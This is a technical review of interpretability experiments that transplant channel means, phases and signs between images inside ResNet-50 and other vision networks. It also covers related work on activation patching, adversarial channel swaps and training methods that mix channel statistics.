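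Later studies looked at magnitude and phase in classifiers' input images. Chen (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, trained networks on images with mismatched magnitudes and phases, and argued that convolutional networks depend more on magnitudes than people do. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) reports that more accurate classifiers depend more on phase, and that transformers generally depend on it more than convolutional networks do. Ricci, Merger and Goldt, in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that simple networks use magnitudes early in training and phases later. These results don't show where the information goes inside a network.

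### Transplants inside ResNet-50

Yıldırım used a ResNet-50 with publicly available ImageNet weights and didn't retrain it. The test images came from the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100. Yıldırım kept only the logits for that dataset's 100 classes, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The unmodified network was right about 93% of the time.

Discarding 900 logits makes the task easier and also affects the transplants' scores. If the full network would assign a damaged state to a class outside the 100, the restricted network must pick one of the 100 instead, which may happen to be the class of one of the two images.

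Yıldırım shuffled the validation images and took 2,488 consecutive pairs in which the two images had different classes. Each image served once as the recipient and once as the donor, which gives 4,976 modified states for every swap at every block. The scores are the shares of predictions that match the donor's class, the recipient's class, and neither. For a share near 93%, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of images adds little uncertainty.

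The table shows how often the network predicted the donor's class. The 16 blocks are numbered from 0.

| What comes from the donor | Early blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-frequency terms only | Almost never | Rises in the last few blocks, to 93% immediately before pooling |
| All other frequencies | Often | Falls in the last few blocks, to almost never before pooling |
| Phase of every frequency | About 70% near block 2 | Declines |
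| Signs, after the block's last ReLU | Almost never | Almost never |
| Signs, before the block's last ReLU | Almost never | Rises in the last few blocks, to 88% |

### The 93% before pooling

Let A_k and B_k be channel k of the recipient and the donor, and let m_k(A) and m_k(B) be their means. The zero-frequency swap changes the recipient's value at location l to

A_k(l) − m_k(A) + m_k(B).

After the swap, every channel k has the donor's mean, m_k(B). If the swap is made immediately before pooling, the head therefore receives the donor's entire pooled vector and produces the same logits as it would for the unmodified donor image. The network must then predict the donor's class exactly as often as it classifies ordinary images correctly, which is about 93% of the time.

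Swapping everything except the zero-frequency terms leaves the recipient's pooled vector unchanged, so the network has to predict the recipient's class just as often. Yıldırım correctly writes that the swap before pooling transplants the class completely, but an untrained network would pass the same test, because its prediction after the swap would always equal its prediction for the donor image, right or wrong. The 93% therefore checks that the code works, while the evidence about what ResNet-50 learned comes from the earlier blocks.

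### The same swap in earlier blocks

Swapping at the input of an earlier block shifts every value in a channel by the same amount. The block's first convolution is 1 by 1, so its output means depend only on its input means and exactly match the donor's. Batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each mean, so it doesn't undo the swap. *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) makes the same point about a similar swap during training. The recipient's spatial remainder can first affect the means at the ReLU that follows.

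Replacing the channel means had almost no effect on the predicted class until the last few blocks, while replacing everything else had a large effect. Yıldırım concludes that ResNet-50 holds class information in spatial patterns for most of its depth and moves it into the channel means just before the head uses them.

Some of this trend comes from the architecture. Guth and colleagues point out that convolutional classifiers shrink the grid and add channels with depth, so variation over space becomes variation across channels. ResNet-50's first block receives 64 channels of 56 by 56 locations, so the swap replaces 64 channel means in a feature map of 200,704 numbers. Just before global average pooling, it replaces 2,048 means in a feature map of 100,352 numbers. Whatever the network learns, 64 means probably can't distinguish 100 classes nearly as well as 2,048 can.

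The mean in a middle block could also contain class information without deciding the prediction, because later blocks add more evidence. The skip connections carry the donor's means forward, but each later block computes its own contribution partly from the recipient's remainder, and these contributions may outweigh the donor's means. Huang and Chang found a similar pattern in their counting transformer. By the middle layers, a probe could decode the count from the classification token with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting that token changed the prediction only when they did it in the final layers. They suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token between the middle and final layers.

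Agrawal and colleagues' results for AlexNet fit this reading. Their classifiers recognised objects about as well from the maximum of each conv-3 channel as from the full maps, so a single number per channel can be informative long before the end of a network. The weak effect of Yıldırım's swap in the middle blocks suggests that the rest of ResNet-50 makes little use of the channel means there, but it doesn't show how much could be decoded from them.

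### A ReLU can undo the swap

The swap may understate how much the means matter, because a later ReLU can undo most of the change. Suppose a recipient's channel is (4, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 1, and the donor's mean is 0.4. The swap gives (3.4, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). If the next block adds nothing to this channel, its last ReLU turns the values into (3.4, 0, 0, 0), whose mean is 0.85, so only a quarter of the change in the mean remains. With one active location out of 49, only about 2% would remain.

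Raising the mean avoids this problem. With a donor mean of 1.6, the channel becomes (4.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), which the ReLU doesn't change. The swap can therefore turn a channel on more easily than it can turn one off. If the recipient's channel responds to one small spot and the donor's channel is inactive, the swap leaves that response almost unchanged, and later layers can still respond to it.

This bias favours the recipient in every block but disappears before pooling, where no ReLU follows, so it could explain part of the rise in the last few blocks. Multiplying each recipient channel by m_k(B)/m_k(A) instead would avoid negative values and could switch channels off, giving (1.6, 0, 0, 0) in the example. But it would also rescale the spatial remainder, so it would test whether the class depends on each channel's overall strength rather than on the zero-frequency term alone. It also couldn't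 activate a channel that is zero everywhere in the recipient.

### Swapping phases

The phase swap is the 1981 experiment applied to each channel. It replaces the recipient's coefficients F_A with

|F_A| · F_B / |F_B|,

which have the recipient's magnitudes and the donor's phases.

For example, a row of four locations might have the values (3, 1, 0, 0) in the recipient and (0, 0, 2, 0) in the donor. The recipient's coefficients have magnitudes 4, √10, 2 and √10, and the donor's coefficients are 2, −2, 2 and −2. Combining the recipient's magnitudes with the donor's signs gives 4, −√10, 2 and −√10, which transform back to approximately (−0.08, 0.50, 3.08, 0.50). The peak is now at the donor's location, but the mean is still the recipient's, 1.

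The swap generally preserves the mean, except when a channel is zero everywhere and its phase is undefined. After a ReLU, the zero-frequency term is a sum of non-negative values, so its phase is 0 in both images and swapping it changes nothing. A phase swap immediately before pooling therefore can't affect any logit. The donor's share would have to fall close to zero by the end of the network, no matter how ResNet-50 had learned to classify.

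That explanation does not apply to the result near block 2, where the network predicts the donor's class about 70% of the time even though every channel keeps the recipient's mean and all its other magnitudes. At that depth, the class depends mainly on where the channels are active. This agrees with the zero-frequency swap and is better evidence, because the donor's information must outweigh everything kept from the recipient.

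All the channels take their phases from the same donor, so the swap also carries over much of the information about which channels are active in the same place. To separate this information from the pattern within each channel, one could shift each of the donor's channels by a different random distance before taking its phases. This would preserve each channel's pattern but disrupt which channels are active together.

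The decline after block 2 is harder to interpret. In the middle blocks, swapping the zero-frequency term still has almost no effect, and swapping all the other frequencies still gives the donor's class. Swapping the other frequencies transfers both their magnitudes and their phases. If the phases alone become less effective, the class must increasingly depend on those magnitudes, or on magnitudes and phases that match.

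A channel's strength affects its magnitudes at every frequency, not just its mean. For example, a single spike of height 4 has a magnitude of 4 at every frequency, so doubling the spike doubles all the magnitudes. Information about channel strength could therefore build up gradually across all frequencies through the middle of the network, before the zero-frequency term alone is enough to change the prediction. The recipient's share under the phase swap would help to test this, but Yıldırım discusses only the donor's share for these blocks. If the recipient's share rises as the donor's falls, the predictions are coming to depend more on channel strength. If the predictions match neither image, the mixed maps are probably just disrupting the classification.

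### Swapping signs

A real number also has a phase in a limited sense, which is its sign. The sign swap gives each of the recipient's values the sign of the donor's value at the same position, without a Fourier transform. Yıldırım first tried this on the output of each block and found almost no effect. After a ReLU, no values are negative, and Yıldırım treats all the signs as positive. The swap therefore leaves the recipient's maps unchanged, and the network makes its usual prediction for the recipient.

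Yıldırım therefore repeated the swap just before the last ReLU of each block, where the sum of the residual branch and the skip connection can still be negative. Suppose the recipient and the donor have these four values:

a = (3, −1, 2, −4)

b = (−2, 5, −1, 3).

Giving a's sizes the signs of b produces (−3, 1, −2, 4), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1, 0, 4). Without the swap, the ReLU would produce (3, 0, 2, 0) for the recipient, a, and (0, 5, 0, 3) for the donor, b. The modified state has the same active units as the donor, with sizes from the recipient.

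The network would not normally use these sizes. The 1 and the 4 come from the recipient's −1 and −4, which the ReLU would have set to zero without the swap, and the 3 and the 2 that would have reached the next layer are gone. In real feature maps, some units are active in both images, and those keep the recipient's original values. But if 30% of units were active in each image, independently, 70% of the active units after the swap would have sizes taken from the recipient's negative values. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the swap removes much of what the recipient's image would have passed on.

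Even with random numbers, the result would be more similar to the donor than to the recipient. If all the values in a and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the result after the ReLU has a correlation of about 0.47 with the donor's output and 0.27 with the recipient's. Yıldırım derives a related result for the state before the ReLU: its cosine similarity to the donor equals the cosine similarity between the two images' magnitudes. This value is high whatever the network has learned, because magnitudes are never negative, so Yıldırım rightly relies on the predicted class instead.

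The change with depth is more informative than the 88%, since the same geometry applies at every block. In the early blocks, the sign swap almost never gives the donor's class, although phase swaps there usually do. The donor's low share could mean that the signs matter less at that stage, or that combining the donor's signs with the recipient's sizes creates so many artificial edges that the network recognises neither image.

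In the last block, the effect on the head is easy to write down. If A_k(l) and B_k(l) are the values before the ReLU and N is the number of locations, the mean of channel k after the swap is

(1/N) Σ |A_k(l)|,

where the sum runs over the locations at which B_k(l) is positive. Suppose a channel is active at 40 of 49 locations for the donor and 5 for the recipient, and that all its values have a size of 2. The swap raises the recipient's mean from 0.20 to 1.63, which is the donor's mean. When sizes vary less than the number of active locations, the sign swap transplants most of the pooled vector.

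The 88% suggests that the number of active locations in each channel is usually enough for the head to identify the class, even with the wrong sizes. Agrawal and colleagues found that a newly trained classifier was nearly as accurate with binarised features as with the original ones. Yıldırım's result extends this to ResNet-50's own head, though the sizes still come from a real image and are not all equal.

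### Replacing the magnitudes with averages

Another experiment seems to contradict the sign swap. Yıldırım kept each image's own signs but replaced its magnitudes with their average over a batch of images, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance. Since the wrong magnitudes do so little harm in the sign swap, one would expect average magnitudes to be harmless too.

The two results agree because the averaging happened after the ReLU. For the same two images, the values after the ReLU are (3, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 3), and their average is (1.5, 2.5, 1, 1.5). All the signs count as positive, so both images get exactly this state. Averaging has removed the difference between zero and non-zero magnitudes, which showed which units were active in each image. If every image in a batch has the same feature maps, they all get the same prediction, and accuracy has to be near 1%.

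The low accuracy therefore results from the procedure and isn't evidence that the exact sizes of active units matter. A more informative test would average the magnitudes before the ReLU. With average magnitudes of (2.5, 3, 1.5, 3.5), the first image would become (2.5, 0, 1.5, 0) and the second (0, 3, 0, 3.5). Each image would keep its own active units but lose their original sizes, and the other image's active units wouldn't be mixed in. If accuracy stayed near 93%, the on-off pattern would be enough to identify the class.

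In the study's vision transformer, by contrast, states can be negative between blocks, so this replacement leaves the signs intact, and accuracy remained above 90%. Swapping the signs made the transformer predict the donor's class 91% of the time in the last block and was already effective in the first. In the last blocks of the study's GFNet and PRISM2D, a network with complex-valued states, phase or sign swaps reached 75% and 76%. Yıldırım sees a shared code in all four networks but acknowledges that "phase" refers to different quantities in them.

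### Training with mixed means

Independent evidence about depth comes from methods that mix the channel statistics of different images during training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, wanted networks to cope with unfamiliar visual styles. Their method normalises each channel of an image to zero mean and unit standard deviation, then gives it the mean

λ m(A) + (1 − λ) m(B),

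where B is another training image and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. It mixes the standard deviations in the same way. The image keeps its own label, and the mixing stops after training.

They tested this on two tasks. The first was to classify seven kinds of object shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one style always left out of the training data. The second was to match pictures of the same person across two datasets. The table gives accuracy for the first task and mean average precision for the second, both in percent. A ResNet has four stages, each made up of several blocks.

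| Stages followed by mixing | Objects, ResNet-18 | People, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| All four | 75.6 | 10.2 |

Mixing after the last stage is harmful, and Zhou and colleagues trace this to the average pooling that follows. By the head's formula, the logits become a weighted average of the two images' logits, with the same weights as in the mixing, but the label is still that of the first image. They mixed images in half of the training passes, and λ is below 0.5 half of the time, so the other image contributes more to the logits than the labelled one in about a quarter of passes. When its class is different, this amounts to training with wrong labels, so the losses in the last two rows are expected.

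Mixing after the first three stages raises accuracy on new styles and doesn't reduce it on familiar ones, where accuracy on held-out images was 99.56% with mixing and 99.50% without. The means in those stages apparently aren't needed to identify the class. In the second task, adding stage 3 to stages 1 and 2 lowers the score from 23.8 to 22.0, so the means may already contain some information about identity by stage 3. These results are compatible with Yıldırım's depth profile. But they are weaker evidence about an ordinary ResNet-50, because a network trained with mixing can learn not to rely on the means, as Fan and colleagues' networks learned not to rely on locations.

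After each convolution, with a probability of 1%, Nuriel and colleagues completely exchanged the means and standard deviations. This raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 77.1% to 77.7%. Higher probabilities reduced accuracy.

They also illustrated what the early statistics contain by swapping them between two images inside a network trained to reconstruct photographs of cars. The output took on the colours and general appearance of the second image but kept the details of the first. If ResNet-50's early means likewise describe mostly colour and brightness, replacing a cat image's means with a dog image's shouldn't make the network classify the cat as a dog.

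### States that no image produces

Any swap before the last layer can create off-distribution states. The zero-frequency swap and the phase swap both produce negative values where a ReLU would not allow them. At block 0, 48% of the predictions in the zero-frequency experiment matched neither image, which Yıldırım attributes to such a state. The block 0 result gives little evidence about where the class information is.

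In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine when it is a problem that an intervention produces unnatural states, and show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r around its centre. The states (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. All possible swaps of single coordinates stay inside the natural region only if it is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

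After a ReLU, every value in a feature map is non-negative, so swapping individual values between two images can't make any of them negative. Swapping the means while keeping each image's spatial remainder can produce negative values, because the mean and the remainder each depend on the values at all locations.

Whether an unnatural state undermines a claim depends on the claim and on the layers after that state. If a change does not affect the next computation's output, it does not undermine claims about that output. Changes to the spatial remainder immediately before pooling do not affect the pooled output, even if they make some values negative.

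The dangerous case is a state that activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units. The outputs of the units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. One of the units computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit is 0 for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the circuit classifies as class A. The entire score comes from this unit, which is active partly because the fourth input is negative, so the intervention only seems to have found what distinguishes the classes.

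The same could happen in ResNet-50 when the next block receives negative inputs. A swap could make the network predict the donor's class through units that play no part in ordinary recognition, or it could fail because the unnatural values interfere with units that do. Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which have no visible effect in one context but alter the output in another.

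One of several remedies they suggest is to project the modified state back into the range of natural states, which in the example restores the fourth input to 0 and removes the effect. The projected state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class A states, and the circuit doesn't assign it to class A either, so an average of natural states can evidently be unnatural too.

Another remedy, for ResNet-50, would be to count the ReLU units in the following block that are active after a swap but inactive for all 5,000 unmodified images. If there were few such units, hidden pathways would be an unlikely explanation.

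The most elaborate remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to transplant. For each modified state h, Grant and colleagues average natural states that have the properties the transplant is supposed to produce. If this average is t, they minimise

½ ‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t),

which pulls the modified state towards natural ones. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this loss alone reduced a measure of the distance between modified and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the transplants worked more than 99% of the time with either method. They warn that smaller distances don't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. The zero-frequency swap also has no learned part for this loss to adjust, so using it here would mean letting a method search for the directions that carry the class and then checking whether they coincide with the channel means.

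A simpler control is to swap the means between two images of the same class. The resulting feature maps would be about as unnatural as those from a swap between classes, but the correct prediction would be the same for both images, so any loss of accuracy would measure the damage from the swap itself. Yıldırım tested only pairs from different classes.

### One network and one preprint

The ResNet-50 results come from a single set of trained weights. Burgert and colleagues found with shuffled images that training affects how much a ResNet-50 depends on spatial arrangement, so the depth at which the prediction starts to follow the means may also differ between sets of weights. Other convolutional networks with global average pooling must give the same result immediately before the pooling layer, but the algebra doesn't determine whether the change occurs in the last two blocks or the last eight.

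One of Yıldırım's controls replaces the donor with a third image and checks that the prediction changes accordingly. It covers PRISM2D and GFNet but not ResNet-50. GFNet predicted the new donor's class 74.5% of the time, as expected, but it also predicted the old donor's class 12.0% of the time (chance is about 1%), even though nothing from that image remained in the state. The preprint does not explain this, and the cause could be anything from a coding error to an unusual choice of images.

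Yıldırım is the only author, and the work doesn't appear to have been replicated or revised. But the code is public and the swaps need no training, so others could easily run the same-class control and test more ResNets.

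## Replacing some channels with another image's

Replacing every channel mean just before pooling with another image's, as in Yıldırım's zero-frequency swap, gives the other image's prediction. Replacing only some channels shows how concentrated the difference between the two images is, because the prediction might change after one channel or only after hundreds. Grant and colleagues call this kind of replacement *activation patching*, whether of a single neuron, a whole layer or anything in between.

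### The margin between two classes

Let A be the class the network predicts for the recipient and B the class it predicts for the donor. The margin of A over B is A's logit minus B's, and channel k contributes (w_Ak − w_Bk) m_k to it.

Now take the channels in a set S from the donor. The constants and all the other channels stay the same, so

change in M = Σ_{k in S} (w_Ak − w_Bk) · (m_k of donor − m_k of recipient).

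Replacing a channel's whole map with another image's has the same effect as replacing only its mean, since global average pooling passes only the mean to the head. Ablation is the special case in which the replacement mean is zero or the channel's average over many images.

Suppose there are four channels and the two classes have equal constants.

| Channel | Recipient's mean | Donor's mean | Weight for A minus weight for B | Change in margin |
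|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The recipient's margin is 4 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0 = 3.9. Replacing channel 1 lowers it to 0.9, and replacing channel 4 as well lowers it to −1.1, which puts B ahead. Replacing all four channels gives −2.1, the donor's margin.

Replacing one channel cannot reverse this pair, because the largest change is −3 and the margin is 3.9. Channel 1 must still be among those replaced, since replacing the other three leaves A ahead by 0.9.

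The changes to the margin add, so the n channels with the most negative changes lower it at least as much as any other n channels. Replacing channels one at a time, starting with the most negative change, until the margin falls below zero therefore uses the fewest channels possible for that pair.

A third class may win instead. Suppose the weights for A minus those for a class C are (1, 0.5, 0, −1.5), again with equal constants. A leads C by 4.5 in the recipient. Replacing channels 1 and 4 puts C ahead of A by 1.5 and B ahead of A by 1.1, so the network predicts C. Replacing channel 2 as well reduces C's lead over A to 0.5 and increases B's to 2.1, so the network predicts B.

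It is still easy to find the smallest number of channels that changes the prediction from A to any other class. Repeating the ordering for each of the other 999 ImageNet classes gives a count for each, and the smallest count is the answer, because the prediction changes as soon as any class scores higher than A. Finding the smallest number that changes the prediction to B is harder, because B has to outscore every other class at once, and replacing a channel may help B against one class but hurt it against another.

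### Why no single channel need hold the class

Suppose the margin is 5 for the recipient and −5 for the donor. If each of 1,000 channels contributes −0.01 to the difference, 501 must be replaced to make the recipient's margin negative. If one channel contributes −6 and the other 999 contribute −4 in total, replacing that one channel is enough. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because the two heads give the same margins for the unmodified images.

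Random transplants can't distinguish them well either, at least on average. If a random fraction p of the channels comes from the donor, the average margin is

M_recipient + p · (M_donor − M_recipient),

which reaches zero at p = 0.5 in both cases. A better measure of concentration is how much the best set of channels outperforms random sets of the same size.

Grant and colleagues note that many forms of patching treat subspaces, not single neurons, as the basic units of a representation. In the pooled vector, the margin between two classes depends on a single direction, even when that direction involves many channels. This direction is d, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Replacing only the recipient's component along d with the donor's gives exactly the donor's margin.

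In the four-channel example, this changes the recipient's means from (4, 1, 2, 0) to about (1.38, 2.31, 1.48, 2.62), and the margin becomes −2.1. The transplant replaces only one dimension but changes every channel, including channel 3, whose mean was the same in both images.

A single channel can also respond to features of several classes. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to separate such a channel by adding a layer that replaces it with three new ones. Two of them each respond to the features of one class, and the third preserves what is needed to recover the original activations. Without this separation, a high mean in the donor's channel could come from either class's features, and transplanting it could raise the logits of both.

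### Related transplants between classes

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have transplanted single channels between images of different classes, though several come close. *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers* (Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor, 2025) identifies the filters most important to a prediction but doesn't replace their activations with another image's. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) shifts many hidden activations together along a direction that points from one class to another. It tries ten fixed distances and reports the one that gives the highest prediction for the target class. If the shift is in the final features, almost any direction that lowers the margin between two classes will reverse their ranking at a large enough distance, so a reversal means little unless the distance is realistic.

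The nearest precedent for replacing selected features is PIECE, a method introduced in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020). It is meant to show people how an image would have to change for a network to put it in another class. PIECE changes some of the features that enter the classifier, then uses an image generator to draw the result.

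PIECE takes its replacement values from the statistics of the target class instead of a donor image. It estimates how often each feature is active in that class and how the feature's active values are distributed. It treats a value as exceptional if its estimated probability is below 5%. For example, if a feature is active in 98% of the images that the network classifies as "8" but is zero in the test image, PIECE can replace the zero with the feature's expected value for an "8".

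PIECE changes a feature only if the sign of its weight for the target class means that the change will raise that class's logit. By the margin formula, this condition isn't quite right, because the change can raise another class's logit more. If the target is "8" and a feature has a weight of 1 for "8" and 2 for "3", raising the feature by one unit increases the lead of "3" by 1. PIECE also starts with the least probable values rather than those that affect the margin most, so it doesn't generally find the smallest set of features. This suits its purpose of producing a plausible image.

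*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) replaces locations in the feature maps of an image of class A with locations from an image of class B. It tries every pairing of a location in the first image with one in the second and chooses the replacement that most increases the probability of B. ResNet-50's final feature maps have 49 × 49 = 2,401 such pairings, but for a given pair of classes, the local logits are enough to identify the best one. It replaces the location in the first image where A's logit exceeds B's by the most with the location in the second where B's exceeds A's by the most.

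### Swaps between a clean image and its adversarial version

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried far more combinations of channels, but their donor was an adversarial version of the same image. They copied selected channels from it into the clean version, which the network classified correctly.

Coppola and Lee did this at the first convolutional layer of three networks. The main attack, Auto-PGD, reduced accuracy on the selected images to 0%, although for the two colour datasets it could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range. The table shows the largest effects they report for a given number of channels.

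| Network | Images | Channels in the layer | Channels replaced | Largest fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | Handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | More than 70 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet | 32 | 4 | More than 50 |

The experiments covered every combination of channels for the two layers with 16 channels, and every combination of up to four channels for EfficientNetV2. The fall of 98 points comes from replacing the most damaging of the 560 possible sets of three channels, and most of the other sets had little effect. The ranking of channels also stayed fairly stable as the number replaced changed. The damage is therefore concentrated in a few channels, at least for this attack.

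Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 with two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. These attacks severely reduced accuracy only when almost all 16 channels came from the adversarial image. Even so, the sets of channels that changed the logits most under one attack tended to be the same under the others. They conclude that the attacks share vulnerable channels but affect the network's internal state in different ways.

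A simpler explanation for the difference in the number of channels may be how far each attack pushes an image past the boundary between two classes. Auto-PGD maximises the error within its limit, so it can push an image far past the boundary. The other two attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they usually stop just past it. Suppose the clean margin is 5 and the 16 channels contribute equally and additively. If the attack lowers the margin to −20, replacing four channels is enough to change the prediction. If it lowers the margin to −0.1, all 16 must be replaced, even though the change is spread equally over the channels in both cases.

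The agreement between the rankings is better evidence of shared vulnerability, but it could still reflect the later layers' general sensitivity to certain channels, not just to adversarial changes in them. Repeating the swaps with random noise of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

Coppola and Lee also found that channels whose filters have larger weights tended to be more vulnerable. But their plots include each filter up to 15 times, once for each number of replaced channels, so the evidence comes from only 16 or 32 filters per network. Large weights amplify changes in the pixels, which could explain the finding, but in a standard ResNet, batch normalisation follows the first convolution. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by, so the size of the weights can't by itself make a channel more vulnerable.

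*CausAdv* (2024) also examines adversarial images channel by channel, but it removes filters from the last convolutional layer one at a time instead of swapping them.

Coppola and Lee's experiments don't test whether a channel can transfer a class from one image to another, because the donor is an altered version of the same image. Their accuracy measure can show that the network stops predicting the correct class, but not which class it predicts instead.

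The two versions of an image also show the same object in the same place, so a replaced channel still lines up with the others. A channel from a different image may not. If a later unit responds only where two channels are both active, changing where one of them is active can stop the unit from responding, as with the independent shuffle. Replacing a single channel in an early layer could therefore disrupt recognition even if neither channel carries class information on its own.

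### Exchanging channel statistics during training

Some training methods exchange a little information about every channel instead of all the information in a few. Nuriel and colleagues gave each channel A of one image the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same channel B in another:

σ(B) · (A − μ(A)) / σ(A) + μ(B).

The label was still the first image's. Besides the ImageNet gain described earlier, the method raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100. The table shows the effect of using it in different parts of the network. Block 0 is the first convolution, and blocks 1 to 4 are the four stages.

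| Where the exchange happens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.1 |
| Block 0 | 76.1 |
| Block 1 | 75.9 |
| Block 2 | 76.1 |
| Block 3 | 76.5 |
| Block 4 | 77.5 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 78.1 |
| All blocks | 77.8 |

In blocks 0 to 2, the exchange makes almost no difference. This fits with early channel means containing little information about the class, but the exchanges may also be too rare to have much effect there, since each happens with a probability of only 1%.

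The gain in block 4 seems to conflict with the MixStyle experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where mixing statistics after the last stage was harmful. But they mixed statistics in half of the training passes, while a 1% chance at each convolution in ResNet-18's last stage affects an image in at most about 5% of passes. Nuriel and colleagues also made the exchange inside the block, where the skip connection can still add the recipient's own signal. In MixStyle, only average pooling separated the mixed statistics from the head.

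Nuriel and colleagues also tried drawing the statistics at random from a standard normal distribution, and accuracy fell to 57.3%. They attribute the drop to the values being unlike those of natural images. If they drew the standard deviations from this distribution too, about half would be negative and would invert the channel's pattern, so the test may exaggerate how much realistic values matter.

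Zhou and colleagues plotted each image's channel means and standard deviations in two dimensions. In the first three stages of the network, the images grouped by style, such as sketch or photograph, and in the fourth they grouped by class. Such plots mainly show the largest differences, so the earlier stages could also contain some class information. During training, replacing an image's statistics after the first three stages with another image's, instead of mixing the two, lowered accuracy on unfamiliar styles only from 82.8% to 82.1%.

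*On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Moment Exchange, a method meant to make networks use these statistics more. For example, a cat image might receive the statistics of a plane image, and the training loss might then give a weight of 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "plane". The network can lower its loss by finding signs of the plane in those statistics.

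The usual version of Moment Exchange exchanges the mean and standard deviation across all channels at each location, not the mean of each channel across locations. If two channels have the values (4, 0) and (2, 0) at two locations, the location means are 3 and 0, while the channel means are 2 and 1. The exchange therefore transfers a spatial outline of the image, which global average pooling would discard.

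Li and colleagues also tested a version that exchanges each channel's mean and standard deviation. They used a three-stage ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, where the baseline error was 26.3%. The error was 26.0% when the exchange came before the first stage, 25.7% before the second and 26.2% before the third. Mixing the labels without exchanging anything gave 26.0%, so only the exchange before the second stage improved on mixed labels alone, by 0.3 percentage points. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1 points, and they chose the best of several settings for each version. This is weak evidence that channel statistics in the middle of a network contain class information that training can use.

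### Exchanging whole channels during training

In *Catch-Up Mix*, Kang, Kang and Kim (2024) went further and replaced whole channels. They argue that networks rely too heavily on a few strong filters, which leaves the others little chance to learn. Their method picks a random layer and calculates each channel's share of the layer's total activation strength in two images. It then takes the channels whose share is highest in the first image compared with the second and replaces them with the second image's.

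Suppose three channels have strengths of 6, 3 and 1 in the first image and 2, 2 and 4 in the second. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 in the second. Channel 1's share drops the most from the first image to the second, so if the method replaces one channel, it takes channel 1 from the second image. The training label becomes two thirds the first image's class and one third the second's.

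The label depends on how many channels are replaced, not on how much they contribute to the logits. Replacing one third of the channels in the final feature maps could change most of the margin or almost none of it.

The table gives error rates in percent for a variant of ResNet-18. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
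|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.98 | 36.98 |
| CutMix | 19.95 | 34.58 |
| Moment Exchange | 19.45 | 34.27 |
| Catch-Up Mix | 17.76 | 30.73 |

Catch-Up Mix applies CutMix to the input image one time in six instead of exchanging channels in a hidden layer, so not all of its gain comes from exchanging channels. Its error is still clearly lower than that of CutMix alone.

Kang and colleagues also removed features in order of their value, and the network trained with Catch-Up Mix kept more of its accuracy. This suggests that training affects how widely a network spreads class information over its channels. If so, reversing the order of two classes should require replacing more channels in the final feature maps of a network trained this way than in those of an ordinary one. This would be easy to check with the margin formula, which needs only the pooled vectors and the head's weights.
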